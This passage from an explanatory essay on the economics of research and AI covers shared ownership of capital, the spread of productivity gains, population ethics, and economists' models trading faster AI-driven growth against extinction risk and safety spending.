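- universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital.

A basic income has to rise with capital income, or it soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy. Basic capital rises automatically, but people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. Either policy could drive investors abroad if one country tried it alone. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would base companies' contributions on their sales within the country, so they could not avoid paying by moving their machines elsewhere.

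Korinek and Lockwood also support shared ownership, through basic capital or public investment funds, and want governments to start before AI has displaced many workers. Shared ownership works as insurance, because everybody would already have a share if AI companies came to own most of the economy. If the companies turned out to be worth little, the public would have only a small stake in them.

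Continued demand for human services would help workers without any new policy. If people spent 10% of their income on services they wanted from other people, total wages in the hundredfold example would rise about 17-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses and sailing boats has not fallen towards zero since engines replaced them, but they think economic theory can't predict the price of old-fashioned human services. Korinek and Suh find that wages would keep growing if rules reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. They also suggest that such rules might not last, because if machines became much fairer judges than people, for example, it would be hard to justify leaving the decisions to people.

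### Do the gains cross borders?

Davidson assumes that 70% of productivity gains in the leading countries eventually spread worldwide, so a 10% rise in those countries leads to a 7% rise globally. Some gains may not spread because, for example, farming methods designed for one climate may be useless in another. Davidson calls the 70% figure arbitrary, and many reviewers of his report thought that all frontier progress would eventually spread. The time this takes matters less than the share that spreads, because at his discount rate of 0.2% a year, waiting 50 years reduces the value of research by only about a tenth.

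On a path that raises income a thousandfold, 70% could mean that 70% of people get the full rise and 30% get nothing. It could also mean that log income elsewhere rises 70% as much as at the frontier, so that a thousandfold rise becomes a 126-fold rise. Under log utility, both versions multiply the affected gains by 0.7. With $\gamma = 2$, the first loses 30% of the benefit, but the second loses less than 1%.

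The income from discoveries might not spread across countries even if the discoveries do. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have been able to catch up because they have many workers whose productivity rises quickly with imported equipment and methods. Once machines can replace those workers, this advantage disappears, and countries' incomes stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Countries with natural resources that AI needs might be exceptions.

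A country could have the most advanced robots in the world and stay fairly poor if foreigners owned them. Growiec and colleagues find that inequality within such a country is the same whether the profits go to foreign owners or to AI systems that control their own property. A tax on capital in the leading countries would help people elsewhere only if those countries shared the revenue. Davidson's 70% figure describes the spread of technology in an economy where people earn their living by working. It is probably too optimistic for an economy where they don't, unless ownership or transfers also cross borders.

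### More people instead of richer people

Economic growth can also increase the population instead of income per person, as it mostly did before the industrial era. Higher output no longer leads to larger families, but Davidson notes that the population could keep growing in the very long run if groups that prefer large families came to make up most of it.

Whether a larger population makes the world better depends on how we add up welfare. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so an extra person with a good life is an improvement. The average view divides that total by the number of people, so an extra person is an improvement only if their life is better than average. The table compares three ways to use a hundredfold rise in output. It again assumes log utility and values a year of life today at 3 units.

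| Use of the extra output | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing, per person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Same population, 100 times the income | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 10 times the population, 10 times the income | 5.3 | 53 |
| 100 times the population, same income | 3 | 300 |

The total view and the average view rank these outcomes in opposite orders. On the total view, it would be better still to have 739 times as many people, each with 14% of today's income and a third of today's wellbeing. Many people find that hard to accept, and philosophers call the extreme form of it the repugnant conclusion. The average view awkwardly implies that adding happy people makes the world worse if they are even slightly less happy than everyone else.

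Davidson raises the possibility that the population could grow a trillion-fold or more if people can exist as simulations on a computer. This would require computers well beyond the Earth, since the physical limit given earlier allows only about ten million times the present population here. On the total view, this population growth would outweigh any rise in income. Reaching that population half a year sooner would add half a year of life for a trillion times as many people as are alive now.

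Simulated people might not be rich. A simulated worker would compete with copies of itself, and if copies were cheap, its pay could fall to the cost of the electricity and hardware needed to run it. That would resemble the pre-industrial economy, in which most workers earned little more than subsistence, except that simulated workers would need computing power instead of food.

None of this adds any welfare unless simulated minds are conscious, because a simulation that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing has no wellbeing to count on either view. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, but on the total view a small probability is enough to dominate the calculation, because a one-in-a-million chance of a population a trillion times today's gives an expected population a million times today's. On the average view, the quality of their lives would matter much more than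 their number. If they were conscious, they would make up nearly the whole population, so the average would depend almost entirely on how good their lives were.

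## How the risk of catastrophe changes the calculation

Research can also create new ways to destroy civilisation. For example, gain-of-function research can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Davidson left such harms out of the 45X estimate and called this a very significant limitation. Counting them could make the return to research negative.

So far, the calculation has included the danger only as the possibility that progress makes humanity end sooner. Several economists have modelled it more directly, by asking how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth.

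### The gamble in *The AI Dilemma*

Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers an AI technology that would greatly speed up growth but might kill everyone. Let $U_0$ be the value of the future without the technology, $U_1$ its value with the technology if humanity survives, and $\delta$ the chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, the technology is worth adopting when

$$(1-\delta)\,U_1 > U_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta < 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_1}$$

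A technology that doubled the value of the future would justify up to a 50% risk of catastrophe, and one that raised it by 5% would justify a risk of just under 5%.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption per person. (The earlier examples used three.)

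In Jones's simplest model, society decides how long to run an AI system that produces growth of 10% a year and a 1% risk of extinction each year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as $v$, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, is below $10\%/1\% = 10$. $v$ starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Under log utility, $v = 6 + \ln c$, where $c$ is consumption relative to today's, so $v$ reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's. With $\gamma = 2$, $v = 7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

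| | Log utility | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of AI-driven growth | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | 55 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

Someone with log utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, turning the AI on would be worthwhile only if $v$ were below 5. Because $v$ is already 6, society should in that case never turn it on, even under log utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

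The one-in-three result also assumes that growth stops permanently when the AI stops running. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* instead includes growth of 2% a year without AI. In a case very close to log utility, this reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports Jones's view that poorer countries may tolerate more risk, because extra income is worth more to them. The entrepreneurs who build AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person.

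### Why infinite income may add so little

Jones's second model compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with a technology that brings either 10% growth or an immediate singularity. In this model, the extinction risk arises only once, at the start.

With $\gamma = 2$, a year's utility is $7 - 1/c$. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones in effect discounts the future at 2% a year, half of which is the yearly chance that a person dies. Without the technology, the value of the future is

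$$U_0 = \int_0^\infty e^{-0.02t}\left(7 - e^{-0.02t}\right)dt = 350 - 25 = 325$$

With 10% growth it is about 342, which gives a cut-off of 4.9%. With infinite income it is 350, which gives a cut-off of 7.1%. Infinite income adds little because ordinary growth would already bring people most of the way to the maximum.

Log utility has no maximum, so infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. A ceiling on income makes this result less extreme. If income jumped to the example's ceiling of 1,000 times today's level and stayed there, the cut-off under log utility would be about 46%. With $\gamma = 2$, it would still be 7.1%.

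### Longer lives

The cut-offs rise sharply if the technology also saves lives. Suppose it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The effective discount rate falls to 1.5%, and with $\gamma = 2$ and 10% growth, the value of the future rises to 458. The cut-off is then $1 - 325/458$, or 29%.

| Effect of the technology | $\gamma = 1.01$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
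|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Singularity | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Singularity, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Extinction and disease both take away years of life, so reducing disease can offset a risk of extinction regardless of how much people value extra income. Even people who get little from extra income might therefore accept a risk of 25% or more, compared with about 4% in the simple model.

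This result assumes that the dangerous technology is responsible for the entire increase in lifespan. If ordinary medical research would have halved the death rate anyway, the 29% cut-off would fall to 4.3%.

### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future births. Jones's model includes these births, but discounting gives them little weight. At a discount rate of 2% a year, wellbeing a century from now counts about a seventh as much as wellbeing today.

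With less discounting, the acceptable risk of a singularity falls towards zero, unless the technology also lengthens lives, in which case the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. This is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. But even if the same number of people were born each year, doubling their lifespans would double total wellbeing, which would justify a 50% risk.

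Another objection Jones notes is that the model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think extinction is worse. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tries several ways of valuing population, and the acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 52%. harsimony also warns against applying such cut-offs repeatedly, because a society that accepted a 30% risk five times would have only a 17% chance of surviving.

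The same method gives the extra extinction risk that would cancel the benefit of the half-year advance on the example path. That risk, shown in the table, equals the gain from the advance divided by the value of the whole future, with a year of life today again worth 3 units.

| Discounting | Log utility | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1 in 310 | 1 in 790 |
| 0.2% a year | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 4,300 |
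| None, with a million years ahead | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 8 million |

These limits are much stricter than Jones's because an advance brings high incomes only half a year sooner, whereas Jones's gamble is between having the technology and never having it.

### When speed makes the future safer

Faster research doesn't always increase the total risk. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, build up with every year that people spend at a certain level of technology. Others come from making a discovery, however long that takes. A third kind may fall as people spend time on safety work. The table shows an invented example of each on the hyperbolic path and under steady growth of 1% a year.

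| Source of danger | Hyperbolic path | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year while income is between 2 and 10 times today's | 18% | 55% |
| 5% for each doubling of income over the same range | 11% | 11% |
| One dangerous step at 10 times today's income, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 2% a year | 3.3% | 0.2% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that concern for survival should usually favour faster progress. If the yearly risk $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$, total risk over the whole path is

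$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

Faster progress (a larger $dA/dt$) reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. Stopping progress would leave humanity exposed to the same yearly risk forever, which makes catastrophe inevitable. A world sent back to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

This helps only if the danger eventually fades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest it might, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, technology makes the world more dangerous at first, and people do little about it. Later they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so they spend enough on safety to bring the risk down. Long-term survival in the model is possible only if $\gamma$ is above 1. Under log utility, where $\gamma$ equals 1, people still value extra consumption too much to spend enough on safety, and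 a catastrophe eventually happens.

In their numerical example, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, half a year's advance would remove a risk of about 1 in 2,000. On the example path, at a discount rate of 0.2%, removing that risk would raise the value of the advance by about three quarters under log utility and more than triple it with $\gamma = 2$.

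But safety has to improve along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which protection improves at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe.

Speed has a different effect if the danger comes from making discoveries. If an experiment's risk doesn't depend on when it takes place, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. Only stopping before the dangerous ones would reduce it. If the risk per year rises with the square of the speed of progress, perhaps because dangerous experiments interact, going twice as fast doubles the total risk. Safety spending can offset this if one measure, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protects against many experiments at once.

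Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further in the 2025 version, finding that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high.

Two objections concern the claim that wealth brings safety:

- *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of an earlier version of the model, in which consumption caused the risk. If technology causes it instead, that model gives little reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, where risk depends on technology, answers this.
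- A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. This is harder to answer, because the newer model assumes that policy is optimal. Its authors accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

The risk of extinction might also keep rising as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. If that risk were 0.1% times the logarithm of income, it would be about 0.7% a year at the example's ceiling, and humanity would last another 145 years on average after reaching it. Reaching the ceiling sooner would then also bring extinction sooner.

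### Engineered pandemics

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to the danger that advances in biology may at some point allow small groups to design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Faster science would bring better health and higher incomes sooner, but the period of danger would also begin sooner.

Clancy's preferred estimate of the return to science is 70X, above Davidson's 45X. If science has no chance of ending civilisation, its benefits outweigh its harms as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year. With 8 billion people alive, that is 12 million deaths a year.

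The available forecasts are much lower. They come from a tournament in which about 170 people debated long-term risks. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters" with good records of predicting short-term events. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median specialist gave about 10%. Even if such a pandemic killed 5% of humanity, a 10% chance of it by 2100 would raise the average annual death rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

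The possible end of civilisation makes the answer uncertain. Clancy infers a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high from the specialists' forecasts as from the superforecasters'. On the specialists' figures, faster science is harmful in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's wellbeing. The example path under log utility is worth about 74 such years at a discount rate of 2%, but nearly 1,500 at Davidson's 0.2%. Whether faster science is desirable could therefore depend on the discount rate. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates, which would make faster science harmful only if the long-run future were worth an enormous amount.

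Clancy also describes how faster science could do lasting harm. AI companies might soon develop defences against engineered viruses, mostly without relying on university research. In that case, speeding up academic biology could give terrorists such viruses before the defences existed.

### When waiting buys safety

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Unlike in his 2003 argument for putting safety ahead of speed, he counts only people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing, they might live another 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction exceeded 97%, because $(1-0.97) \times 1400$ is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years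 to the 40 they have left, the limit would be 33%.

People don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. Suppose safety work reduces the risk $p$ at a yearly rate $k$, while people have a 2.5% chance each year of dying before the launch. Ignoring the small value of the years spent waiting, it is best to launch once $p$ falls to

$$p^* \approx \frac{0.025}{k + 0.025}$$

| Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
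|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | none |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 50% | 5% | 5 years |

In a fuller model, Bostrom finds that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and a short wait is enough when it is fast. He expects the fastest progress just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many cases the best plan is therefore to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

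These results concern the interests of people alive today. In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct perspective. Giving weight to future generations would favour waiting longer, for the reason he gave in 2003.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies a delay in which a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops more capable AI on its original schedule, shifted by the length of the delay. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so after a one-year delay it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety research.

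In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Starting with safety research and allowing up to a year's delay can cut the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If it reduces the risk much less than Gan assumes, a year's delay won't be enough to reach 8%.

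Slowing progress might not help by itself. In Gan's model, it doesn't reduce the danger of each new advance, and it prolongs the danger from systems already in use. A delay is worthwhile only if it makes later advances safer.

### Paying for safety or for speed

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

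The best amount to spend on safety also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output a year on safety, even without counting future generations. If the calculation also counts as many future people as are alive today, the figure rises to 29.5%.

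Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

Spending on safety therefore doesn't require a belief that the distant future matters enormously. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the same is true of catastrophes in general, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent them than governments do. They also argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people today.

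The half-year advance on the example path was assumed to cost 1% of one year's output. Under Jones's baseline, spending the same money on safety would reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 29,000. Without discounting, safety spending would do more good than the advance if humanity would otherwise last more than about 10,000 years under log utility, or 3,600 years with $\gamma = 2$. If the example path had only a one-in-ten chance and incomes otherwise stayed the same, the threshold under log utility would fall to about 2,700 years. These figures depend on Jones's guess about how well safety spending works.

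Open Philanthropy's team for the long-term future prefers reducing the risks of a growth-transforming technology to making it arrive sooner, because the team expects reducing the risks to do more good. Davidson doubts that ordinary research would be the best use of money even for a funder who gave some weight to both the long-term future and present-day poverty, because there are better ways to spend money on each.
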